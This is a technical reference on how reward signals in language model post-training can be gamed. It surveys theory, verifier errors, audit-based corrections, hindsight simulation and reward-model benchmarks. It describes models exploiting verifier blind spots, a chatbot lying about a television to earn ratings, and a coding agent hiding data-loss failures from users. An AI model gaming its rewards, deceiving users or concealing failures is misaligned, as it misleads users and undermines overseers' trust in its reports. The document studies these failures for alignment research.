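# How well reward signals in language model post-training resist gaming, and which methods have been tested for it

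## Four sources of reward in language model post-training, and what gaming them means

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage called post-training, often on worked examples first and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, some procedure gives each response a number called the reward signal, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

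Developers want language models to give helpful answers or write working programs, but they can rarely compute either of those directly. The reward signal is therefore nearly always a proxy, a related quantity that they can compute and hope will track what they want. Sometimes the model increases the reward without doing what its developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking, or gaming.

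### The training loop

Each turn of the loop starts with a prompt, such as a maths problem. The model samples several responses, which differ because sampling is random. The reward source scores each one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring responses more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable.

A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each response with the others drawn for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from the response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of four earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Training then pushes the model toward the rewarded answer with a weight of about +1.7 and away from each of the others with a weight of about −0.6. If all four earn the same reward, the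 weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Because the calculation uses only the rewards, a wrong answer that the scorer accepts gets the same +1.7 as a right one would, so a model can learn to game the reward without intending to.

Most recipes add a brake. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write the usual objective as

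expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

where the reference model is typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. KL divergence measures how differently the two models spread probability over possible responses. It is zero when they agree and grows as the trained model favours text that the reference model would seldom have written. The coefficient β sets the price of each departure. The penalty limits gaming because a scorer tends to be least reliable on text unlike anything its makers had in view, but it taxes honest improvement and gaming alike. Some recipes do without it: Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, ran GRPO with no effective KL penalty. The same divergence also serves as a common gauge of optimisation pressure, meaning how far training has pushed the model towards the reward.

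### Where the reward comes from

The classic source is a **learned reward model**, a second network that scores responses. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, the standard example, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank model outputs, trained a network to predict which output the contractors would prefer, and used that network's score as the reward (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The usual training objective pushes the score of the preferred response above the score of the rejected one, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. During reinforcement learning, the network scored new responses with no human labels to correct it. Developers can also have another AI model rank the outputs, and the reward model then inherits that model's blind spots.

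A **verifier** judges a response correct or incorrect. For a maths problem, it extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. For code, it runs the program on a set of tests, and for formal mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean verifies the proof. A verifier is often much safer than a learned score, but it is still a program and can have errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, gives the example of a checker that matches strings, which may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", even though the two are equal.

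Model judges and rubrics lie between these two sources. A rubric lists weighted criteria, a language model marks each one as met or unmet, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the met criteria divided by the sum of the positive weights. For example, a medical rubric might give +5 for advising emergency care, +3 for asking about current medication and −4 for recommending an unsafe dose. A response that advises emergency care but also recommends the unsafe dose would score (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) describes rubrics as a bridge between strictly verifiable rewards and subjective human preferences. A judge checks responses against a stated criterion, as a verifier does, but it is also a neural network, and well-chosen text can sway it just as it can sway a reward model. Evidence about answer checkers therefore can't be assumed to apply to judges.

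A **simulated outcome** is a reward computed from what happens in a simulation after the model responds. For example, a model advises a simulated shopper, who then either buys a kettle or leaves, and a purchase earns a reward of 1. In another case, an agent has to cancel a booking, and a program then checks a mock database to see whether the booking is gone.

A **user signal** is a reward taken from users' approval or behaviour, such as a thumbs-up, a heart reaction, or a suggested code edit that the programmer keeps. Developers may feed these signals through a reward model first. Liu and colleagues list CausalRM, a method that trains a reward model on users' feedback while correcting for noise and selection bias (the users who leave feedback are not a representative sample of all users).

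This report classifies rewards from simulated people by what the reward is, regardless of who is simulated. In RLVER, another method in the survey by Liu and colleagues, a language model plays a user and gives an emotion score after each reply. The whole setup is artificial, but the score represents a user's feeling about the reply, so it counts as a simulated user signal, as a simulated thumbs-up would. A simulated purchase is an event, so it counts as a simulated outcome. The distinction matters because flattery can win simulated approval much as it wins real approval, whereas a check on whether a database changed doesn't depend on approval. Purchases are a borderline case because a false claim can persuade someone to buy.

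### What counts as gaming

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, formally define a reward as hackable if it ranks some pair of behaviours in the opposite order from the real goal. In their example, a robot should clean three rooms of equal worth but earns reward only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic earns a reward of 1 and delivers 1 unit of real value, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0 and delivers 2. They also prove that, across all possible policies, every reward is hackable apart from trivial exceptions.

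Hackability concerns what could happen, while gaming here means actual behaviour by a given model that raises the reward signal without advancing the intended goal, or while setting it back. This definition is slightly wider than those that require the goal to suffer, because it includes runs in which the reward rises and progress on the goal stalls. Overoptimisation is the stage of training in which the reward keeps rising while performance on the goal declines, often after an early period in which both rose. Researchers have fitted scaling laws to learned reward models to study how this turning point changes with model size.

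The basic problem with verifiers is the false positive, a wrong response that the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found one answer checker accepting answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or larger. The false-positive rate is the fraction of wrong responses that the verifier accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also defines the hacked share, which is the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. The two can differ widely. Suppose a model answers 100 problems and gets 10 right, and the checker accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. The checker then accepts 10 right answers and 9 wrong ones. The false-positive rate is 10%, but the hacked share is 47%, so nearly half of the responses that training reinforces are wrong.

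Whether that matters depends on the kind of error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random noise from systematic error. Among right answers, or among wrong ones, random noise doesn't depend on what the response contains, so a model cannot learn to produce it. Suppose a verifier randomly accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. Right answers then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, which weakens the training signal but still favors right answers. Gupta and Joshi report that under a fixed training budget or a KL penalty, noise can lower final accuracy as well as slow learning.

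A model can learn to produce whatever triggers a verifier's error. Egashira and colleagues took an arithmetic task with an exact verifier and altered the verifier to accept any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it. Its arithmetic stayed mostly sound, but its performance levelled off below what training with the unaltered verifier reached. When the word was "python", the model began to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and its arithmetic collapsed. A verifier error leads to gaming only if the model can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it.

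Tampering is a more drastic route, in which the model interferes with the process that produces the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use the word only for such interference and exclude gaming of a reward function. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the boundary somewhat imprecise. This report follows their usage and counts tampering as one kind of gaming, because that makes the evidence easier to compare. Researchers who study tampering usually have to make it possible on purpose. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), for example, the model has write access to the environment that evaluates it, and the testbed's designers do not present it as typical of production systems.

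### What the model can influence

Each source gives the model something different to exploit. A learned reward model usually stays fixed during a run, and the language model cannot edit it, but training can push the language model towards text that the reward model overrates. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list the usual candidates for overrating: length, deference, polished formatting and an authoritative tone. These features correlated with approval in the human comparisons used to train the reward model, and they are easier to produce than better content.

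Verifiers have more parts that can fail. Gupta and Joshi locate errors at four points: the answer key, the step that extracts and normalises the answer, the checker or test suite, and any access that lets the model alter the checker or its surroundings. The first three can have blind spots that a model exploits. With access, the model can also target the checking code, which becomes a practical concern once the model is an agent that can write files and run commands.

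A model rewarded for simulated outcomes can exploit the simulator's rules. If customers in a simulated store never return a product, overselling carries no penalty, so training doesn't discourage it. When a language model plays the customer, the model being trained can also exploit the customer model's weaknesses as a reader.

When reward comes from user signals, a model can game it by changing what users believe. Users press thumbs-up on answers that seem right, and a model can make a wrong answer seem right. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms shape their users' emotional state to collect more "likes", but offer no evidence for it. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others in which training on human feedback made language models more persuasive, and human evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. Such gaming is harder to detect than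 a blind spot in a reward model, which an auditor can still find later, because a misled user will sincerely report that the answer was good.

### Why gaming needs a second measure to be visible

A rising reward curve looks the same whether the model is improving or gaming the reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) shows this using access gates, programs that allow or block a request based on ten features such as the tool, the target domain and the level of authorisation. A language model of about 4 billion parameters had to explain the gates' decisions by citing the features responsible. Only 124,416 combinations of features exist, so a computer can work out exactly which features decided each case.

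One of the training rewards checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Citing extra features never makes them less sufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations. One explanation from late in training cites eight features when three are enough. After 150 training steps, the reward on held-out cases was 0.940, but the exact score, which penalises padding, had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised it to an average of 0.871 over two runs, so the model could learn the task, and the flawed reward caused the decline.

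The experiment covers one narrow task and small models. In all ten replication runs, the model performed worse when trained with the flawed reward than with the exact one, and in seven the gap exceeded two standard errors. The size of the gap did not replicate. Random reward errors in the same testbed only weakened learning.

Few tasks can be scored exactly. For the rest, researchers use an independent measure of the intended goal that plays no part in training, such as hidden tests, a stronger reward model, a table of known facts, or a human panel. The measure must also not share the weakness that the model is exploiting, or the training reward and the independent score will rise together. Plesner and colleagues train models with cheap judges and evaluate them with three expensive ones from different companies, which they call golden verifiers. They warn that these remain imperfect and may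 share biases with the cheap judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also separates the judge's mistakes from faults in the rubric. Giving a stronger panel the same rubric as the training judge exposes the judge's mistakes, but neither can detect what the rubric leaves out, so faults in the rubric need a separate comparison.

### Five grades of analysis

Researchers who propose training methods vary greatly in how hard they look for gaming. The scale below, which is specific to this reference and not an established standard, grades that effort. The five example papers are invented, and each proposes a way to train a coding model with unit tests as the reward.

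| Grade | What the paper does about gaming | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not mention it | Reports that the share of passed tests rose from 40% to 70% |
| 1 | Mentions it | Reports the same rise and adds a paragraph warning that a model might write code that fits only the tests |
| 2 | Tests the reward function without training | Writes 500 deliberately broken programs and counts how many pass the tests |
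| 3 | Trains a model on the signal and scores it by an independent measure | Trains on the visible tests and runs a larger hidden suite on the trained model |
| 4 | Does the same with the pressure raised or an exploit planted | Also trains four times as long without a KL penalty, or leaves the expected outputs in a readable file and counts the runs that copy them |

A grade doesn't show whether the method held up. A paper at grade 4 may report severe gaming, and a method at grade 0 may be sound but untested. The step from grade 2 to grade 3 matters more than it may seem, because a fixed set of bad responses contains only the tricks its makers thought of. Gupta and Joshi report that a reward model for reasoning steps resisted deliberate attacks on its inputs, but a language model trained against it still learned to game it.

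The difficult cases are around grade 3. Many papers evaluate on new problems but score them with the same verifier that supplied the reward. Using new problems guards against memorisation, but not against an exploit that gets the verifier to accept wrong answers on every problem, so these papers stay below grade 3 however large their held-out sets are.

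## What theory proves about when a reward can be gamed

The five grades are for experiments and don't apply to proofs. A proof starts from assumptions about the reward, the model and the training process, and its conclusion holds for every system that meets them. Proofs can therefore settle questions that no number of training runs could, such as whether an ungameable proxy exists. But real post-training meets the assumptions only roughly, and they often fit one source of reward better than another.

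### Almost every proxy is hackable

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, it gives the probability of each response to each prompt. Skalse and colleagues compare the average proxy reward and the average true reward that policies earn. They call the two rewards unhackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains no pair π and π′ for which

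J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's average total reward. With an unhackable pair, any change of policy within the set that raises the proxy leaves the true reward at least as high as before.

Over the set of all stochastic policies, the theorem's trivial exceptions are pairs of rewards that rank all policies in the same order and pairs in which one reward is constant. A proxy that ranks policies in the same order as the true reward is as good as the true reward, and a constant proxy provides no training signal.

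A reward can be gamed even if it never reverses the user's ranking of any two responses, because average reward is linear: it equals the reward for each action multiplied by how often the policy takes that action, summed over all actions. Suppose a maths problem has three possible responses: A is correct and clear, B is correct but almost unreadable, and C is wrong. A user values them at 1, 0.6 and 0, while an error-free answer checker gives them rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The checker never reverses the user's order between single responses, but a language model samples its responses, so its policy can be a mixture. A policy that always gives B has an average reward of 1 and an average value to the user of 0.6. A policy that gives A 80% of the time and C 20% of the time averages 0.8 on both measures. Moving from the mixture to B therefore raises the reward and makes the user worse off.

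On a graph with proxy reward on the horizontal axis and true value on the vertical axis, the three responses are the corners of a triangle, and mixtures of them fill its interior. Any triangle with nonzero area contains two points where one has a higher proxy reward but a lower true value than the other. Such pairs disappear only if the triangle collapses onto a rising line, or onto a line where the proxy reward or the true value is constant. The same argument applies to longer tasks if response probabilities are replaced with counts of how often a policy takes each action in each situation.

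Skalse and colleagues assume a finite number of situations and actions, but nothing about where the reward comes from, so the theorem covers all four sources. It still holds when we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy. It does not hold for a finite set of policies, because every such set has at least one non-trivial unhackable pair of reward functions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves unhackability relative to just two policies, the optimum for its repaired reward and the reference policy. The guarantee does not cover the policies that training passes through between those two.

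The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because a reward counts as hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite order. This holds even if the loss of true reward is slight and training is unlikely to move between those two policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard clearly too restrictive. It argues that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal and set a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and leave open whether a hackable proxy can be safe under limited optimisation.

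### When a KL penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when the KL penalty, the usual way to limit optimisation, is enough. In the paper, the proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward's error. Whether the penalty is enough depends on how often X takes extreme values.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose the starting model produces a response scoring above t with probability 1/t². Training raises that probability to 10/t without changing the relative probabilities among responses above t or among those below it. The average reward rises by about 10 or more, because responses worth at least t now appear 10/t of the time. At t = 1,000, the probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, and the trained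 model's KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.08 nats (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms). At t = 1,000,000, the average reward rises by at least as much, but the divergence is about 0.00015 nats. With a light tail, such as a probability of e^(−t), raising the probability to 10/t produces a divergence close to 10 nats however large t becomes.

The theorem generalises this example. If the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any limit on KL divergence from the starting model, some policy stays within the limit and has an average reward above the target. Such a policy behaves like the starting model almost all the time, so if true value is light-tailed, its average true value stays close to the starting model's, even when its average reward is arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying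 that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result also applies to language models when the reward depends only on the finished text.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the optimal policy's true value without limit. They accept that independence seems to fail in practice. It fails, for example, when a reward model overrates long answers and padding also makes answers worse. Replacing the penalty with selection, which keeps only responses whose reward exceeds a high threshold, gives results that depend in the same way on whether the tails are heavy or light.

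The result matters most for learned reward models, whose scores usually have no fixed ceiling, and it would also apply to a simulated profit without a cap. A verifier that returns 0 or 1, or a thumbs-up, cannot produce the effect because a bounded reward has no extreme values to exploit. Strictly speaking, a model with a limited context length cannot have a heavy-tailed reward, since it has finitely many inputs. Whether the result applies in practice therefore depends on how well a heavy tail describes the scores over their actual range.

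Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, though scores on random text were ambiguous for one reward model. The best token sequence found in a direct search for high rewards scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. But the chat model was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This is evidence of light tails in two small models, and the search could have missed better exploits. Even with heavy tails, the theorem shows only that catastrophic policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both reward and KL, which could still allow real improvement.

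### What a verifier's errors do to the incentive

A bounded reward can still pay for wrong answers. Let p be the true pass rate, the fraction of a model's responses that are correct. Let TPR be the verifier's true-positive rate, the fraction of correct responses that it accepts, and FPR its false-positive rate. If errors do not depend on how a response is written, then

expected reward = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

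With p = 0.3, FPR = 0.1 and TPR = 0.95, the expected reward is 0.1 + 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.355. Each extra percentage point of correct answers adds 0.0085 to the expected reward. As long as TPR exceeds FPR, the only way to raise the expected reward is to answer more problems correctly.

Now suppose the checker always passes one wrong template, perhaps an oddly formatted answer that crashes it. The model can use that template on some share of problems and answer the rest as before.

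| Share of problems answered with the template | Expected reward | True pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.355 | 0.300 |
| 25% | 0.516 | 0.225 |
| 50% | 0.678 | 0.150 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Even a model that solved every problem would earn less than the template does, averaging only 0.95 because the verifier rejects one correct answer in twenty. An audit before training might easily miss the template, because if it appears once in 10,000 wrong answers, the measured false-positive rate is still about 10%. That rate describes the responses the model wrote before training, and training changes what the model writes.

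A less reliable template benefits weaker models more. If it passes 40% of the time, it earns 0.4 on average, which is more than the 0.355 that a model with a true pass rate of 0.3 earns by answering properly, but less than the 0.525 that a model earns at 0.5. On individual problems, the template likewise earns more than a real attempt wherever the model's chance of success is below about 35%, so a model could use it on hard problems and still answer easy ones properly.

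### When accepted errors take over

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* turns this incentive into a theory of training. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The analysis assumes a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response, so TPR = 1, and idealised training that follows the exact gradient of the reward in continuous time. Write a for the fraction of responses that the verifier accepts and h for the hacked share among them. The fraction of correct responses is then a × (1 − h). If acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while the hacked share rises from 30% to 35%, correctness improves from 42% to 45.5%. If the hacked share rises to 50% instead, correctness falls to 35%. The paper proves that reward rises while correctness falls exactly when, at some moment,

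a × (growth rate of h) > (1 − h) × (growth rate of a)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted responses shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained from greater acceptance.

Two effects determine whether the hacked share grows. The first, which the paper calls hack bias, comes from hacks already among the accepted responses. The larger their share, the more they shape the next update. The second, called leakage, comes from shared weights. An update that favors correct responses over rejected ones may also favor hacks over correct responses, or the reverse. In the simplest case, with one response of each kind and a separate weight for each, the hacked share grows whenever the hack is already more probable than the correct response.

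A simulated choice problem illustrates both forces. The simulation started with two-thirds of responses accepted. Correctness improved throughout when 10% of those accepted responses were hacks, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%. Even with the starting share held at 30%, changing only the features of the rejected responses could make the decline start earlier or prevent it.

### Why the training record cannot expose the errors

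*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that developers cannot be sure of detecting these errors by monitoring training if they rely only on the verifier's own feedback. The proof compares two worlds with the same prompts, model and verifier. In one, every accepted response is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Training uses only the verifier's feedback, so both worlds produce identical responses, rewards and weights. A monitor that uses only this record must give the same result in both, so it will be wrong in one of them.

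A similar argument applies to controlling hacks. If a verifier accepts both correct responses and wrong ones (hacks), swapping which are correct leaves the training record unchanged. A correction based only on that record would act the same way in both cases, so if it suppresses hacks in one, it suppresses correct answers in the other. No such correction can guarantee, for every possible labeling, that it will reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers. Monitoring can still help if it uses information beyond the verifier's verdict. For example, a monitor that can check the arithmetic in a response can rule out many of the possible labelings.

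A KL penalty provides no such information, because it limits how far the policy moves regardless of direction. In the idealised setting, a model that starts at the reference policy with acceptance a₀ stays within a KL divergence of (1 − a₀)/β from it, and the probability of a hack changes by at most the square root of half that divergence. With a₀ = 0.4 and β = 10, the change is at most 17 percentage points. With β = 0.1, the formula gives 173 points, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 100.

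The paper's remedy is to audit some accepted responses for correctness. The simplest correction pushes the model away from the errors that the audits find, but because correct responses share the same weights, it can suppress them too. Projected audit correction first removes the part of this push that would change the acceptance rate. At that instant, every reduction in hacks then becomes an equal gain in correct responses. If the audits cover every hack that the model produces and the correction stays strong enough, the hacked share at time t is at most

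e^(−λκt) × h₀ + D/(4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

Here h₀ is the initial hacked share, λ is the strength of the correction, κ is a lower bound on its effectiveness, and D is an upper bound on the pressure towards hacks. With D = 0.4 and λκ = 1, the limit settles at 10% whatever the value of h₀. If the verifier also rejects some correct responses, the guarantee no longer covers total correctness.

An experiment in the paper tested the theory outside these ideal conditions by training Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to turn six digits into twelve using a table of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. Training lasted 20 rounds, with 320 sampled responses and no KL penalty. The results below are averages over five runs, except those for the starting model, which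 all the runs shared.

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Simple correction, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Simple correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

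With the projected correction, auditing a quarter of accepted responses took about 72 labels per run, against 293 for full auditing, and performed almost as well. The projection mattered less than the theory might suggest, since the simple correction reached a final correctness at least as high. With full auditing, the projected version only improved faster, reaching 85.0% correctness on a separate set of problems after five rounds, against 65.6% for the simple one. The experiment also made gaming easy, because the model had been taught to copy the hint before reinforcement learning began and already did so in 39% of test responses. The runs show how training amplifies a known exploit and how audits reverse the process, but they do not show a model discovering an exploit on its own.

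### Forecasts that the model can influence

What a model tells human evaluators can change how they judge its response, whereas a fixed verifier's way of judging stays the same. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies people who rate advice before they have seen its consequences. Their ratings depend on a forecast of those consequences, and the advice itself influences that forecast.

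Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, but the only television available is 4K. Buying an 8K set would be worth 1 to her, buying the 4K set is worth −1, and leaving the shop is worth 0. If the chatbot tells her the truth, she leaves. If it claims that the set is 8K and she believes this with 90% confidence, she buys it and expects a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If she rates the conversation as it ends, based on the value she expects, the lie scores 0.8 and the truth scores 0.

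Liang and colleagues call this forecast the foresight value. Their alternative, the hindsight value, uses a world model, which predicts what happens next, to simulate the purchase before the evaluator gives a rating. In the simulation, the shopper discovers that the set is 4K. The crucial assumption is that the world model's predictions about the product do not depend on what the chatbot said. When a language model serves as the world model, designers can meet this condition by leaving the conversation out of its prompt.

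The method can still reward the chatbot for lying if the world model is inaccurate. Suppose the world model has no product data and wrongly gives the television a 70% chance of being 8K. A purchase then earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, while leaving earns 0, so lying again increases the reward. Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even with an inaccurate world model, because the chatbot has no incentive to distort errors that it cannot affect. This is only partly right. Independence prevents the chatbot from changing the simulated outcome of a purchase, but the conversation still influences what the shopper does, as any useful advice must. The chatbot can therefore gain reward by steering shoppers towards products that the world model overrates.

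The independence can also fail. If the world model reads the conversation, it may repeat the false claim as a fact about the television. If the chatbot and the world model share weights that training updates, the simulator's errors can become correlated with the chatbot's behaviour. The evaluator's rating also depends on the conversation as well as the simulated outcome, so a charming conversation can raise the rating of a bad outcome.

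Simulated hindsight can also miss a false claim when it shows only the outcome of the option the user chose. In one of the paper's examples, a shopper wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommends a $950 model as the only suitable one, although a $770 model also qualifies. The shopper learns that the purchased dishwasher has adjustable racks but never finds out whether the cheaper one does too.

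The theorem in *RLHS* bounds the error from showing an evaluator only N future steps. It assumes that the evaluator's choices follow a standard model of noisy preference. The difference in value that this evaluator perceives is off by at most γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), where γ discounts later rewards and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound falls from 3.1 at 10 steps to 0.05 at 50. This supports longer simulations, provided that the simulated events are accurate, but the theorem does not address any of the problems above. The case for independence relies on the definitions and on the training experiments, in which hindsight feedback improved real outcomes.

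### Hidden actions and changing preferences

User signals are also vulnerable when people cannot see everything a model has done. Lang and colleagues (2024) analysed this case, and Liang and colleagues summarise the main concern, which is that a system can have an incentive to withhold information to avoid negative feedback.

Suppose a coding agent moves customer records between databases and loses some of them in one job out of ten. The user sees only the log. If the agent hides every failure, all logs look clean, and a user who knows this will give a clean log a 90% chance of success. Let the reward equal the user's confidence that the job succeeded. The agent then gets 0.9 for hiding a failure and 0 for reporting it. With this user, an agent that always reports failures would average 0.81, and one that hides them would average 0.9. The user's scepticism lowers the reward for every clean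 log, but the agent still does better by hiding failures. A record that the agent cannot edit would remove this advantage. Hindsight simulation would help only if it revealed the loss.

The problem is harder when the model changes what people want. In *RLHS*, the user's preferences stay fixed while beliefs and outcomes vary. Suppose someone asks for help spending less time online, but after months of tailored suggestions comes to enjoy spending more time there and sincerely gives the assistant a thumbs-up. Even a perfect simulation of the future would not determine whether the assistant had done well, because the answer depends on whether it is judged by the user's earlier or later preferences. The definition of hackability doesn't resolve this either, because it requires a single true reward for comparison.

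*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) models a system whose actions can change the reward function by which people judge it. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment in this setting and finds that each either allows influence that people might not want or makes the system too cautious. Training on user signals can therefore change the goal that those signals already measure imperfectly.

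### How easily training finds an exploit

None of these theorems estimates how likely training is to find an exploit. Skalse and colleagues prove that a bad pair of policies exists, and Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies get enormous reward while staying close to the starting model. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the growth condition applies only when the model already has some probability of producing a hack, and that probability may be tiny.

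The number of responses sampled strongly affects whether a training run finds an exploit. Suppose that once in 100,000 responses, the starting model writes a wrong template that the verifier always accepts, and that training has not yet changed this rate. For the same exploit and verifier, a run with 320 responses has a 0.3% chance of producing the template at least once. A run with a million responses would produce it about ten times on average, and almost certainly at least once.

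Under GRPO, how strongly training reinforces an exploit depends on the other responses in its group. A template that passes while the other seven responses fail gets a weight of about +2.6, but it gets zero if they also pass. A rare exploit is therefore reinforced most on problems that the model cannot yet solve, though one successful sample may still be too little for it to spread. Whether it spreads also depends on similar responses earning partial or occasional reward, which would let training approach the exploit gradually.

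## Tests of the reward function before any training

Researchers can look for exploits without training a language model by giving a fixed reward function responses whose quality they already know and counting its errors. This is grade 2 on the scale above. It is popular because the alternative is to train and evaluate a new language model for each reward model, which Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) call prohibitively expensive in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*.

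Such a test can show that an exploit exists, but not whether a model in training would find it.

### Benchmarks for learned reward models

The usual test gives a reward model one good response and one or more bad responses to the same prompt. The reward model passes if it scores the good response highest.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, so random scoring would pass 25% of the time. The best reward model in the paper's results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It passed 98.4% of the tests for off-topic answers, but only 66.3% of those for precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The bad responses are mostly ordinary mistakes, or mistakes that a language model made on request. The benchmark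 therefore measures errors on fairly typical text, and is weaker evidence of how well reward models resist deliberate attacks.

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether style can outweigh substance in reward model scores. They wrote each good and bad response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The hard comparisons pair a good response with a bad one in a more elaborate style. In one example, a correct sentence linking Schrödinger's cat to quantum superposition scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong version's score to 4.66. On the hard comparisons, a leading reward model of the time preferred the good response in only 46.6% of cases, slightly below the 50% expected from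 random guessing.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models, some from 2024 and some newer, on the hard comparisons. On chat prompts, seven of the eight were right less than a third of the time.

The same paper introduces REWARDHACKBENCH, a set of 1,203 pairs of good and bad responses covering 13 types of exploit. For 784 of the pairs, two New York attorneys drafted or revised legal questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to add one fault while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark. A reward model makes an error when it scores the bad response at least as high as the good one. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates among the eight reward models.

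| What the bad response does | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cites invented cases or statutes | 2% | 66% |
| Adds legal jargon without substance | 13% | 39% |
| Adds real citations that do not support the point | 4% | 54% |
| Leaves out part of a legal test | 21% | 54% |
| Reverses the burden of proof | 0% | 13% |
| Bends the reasoning towards what the user wants | 1% | 49% |
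| Replaces the answer with disclaimers | 1% | 36% |
| Removes warranted caveats such as "likely" | 23% | 79% |
| Answers a similar but different question | 10% | 55% |
| Follows an altered instruction | 4% | 57% |
| States factual errors confidently | 19% | 38% |
| Hides natural flaws under polished writing | 5% | 12% |
| Uses a hand-made distraction | 13% | 57% |

Each rate comes from 46 to 134 test pairs, so small differences mean little and the wide ranges matter more. Across all 13 types, the reward models erred on 16% to 32% of pairs, but a model with a good average could still fail badly on one type. Larger reward models were not reliably more accurate, and one with 20 billion parameters had a higher overall error rate than one with 3 billion.

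### Repairing a reward model without training it

HARVE is also the name of a method for reducing these errors. A reward model of this kind turns a response into a list of numbers, its hidden state h, and computes the score as w · h, where w is a fixed list of weights. For each exploit type, HARVE takes the pairs on which the reward model erred and averages the difference between the bad and the good hidden states. These averages define a set of directions linked to the exploits. The method then changes the weights:

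w_new = w − α × (the part of w that lies along those directions)

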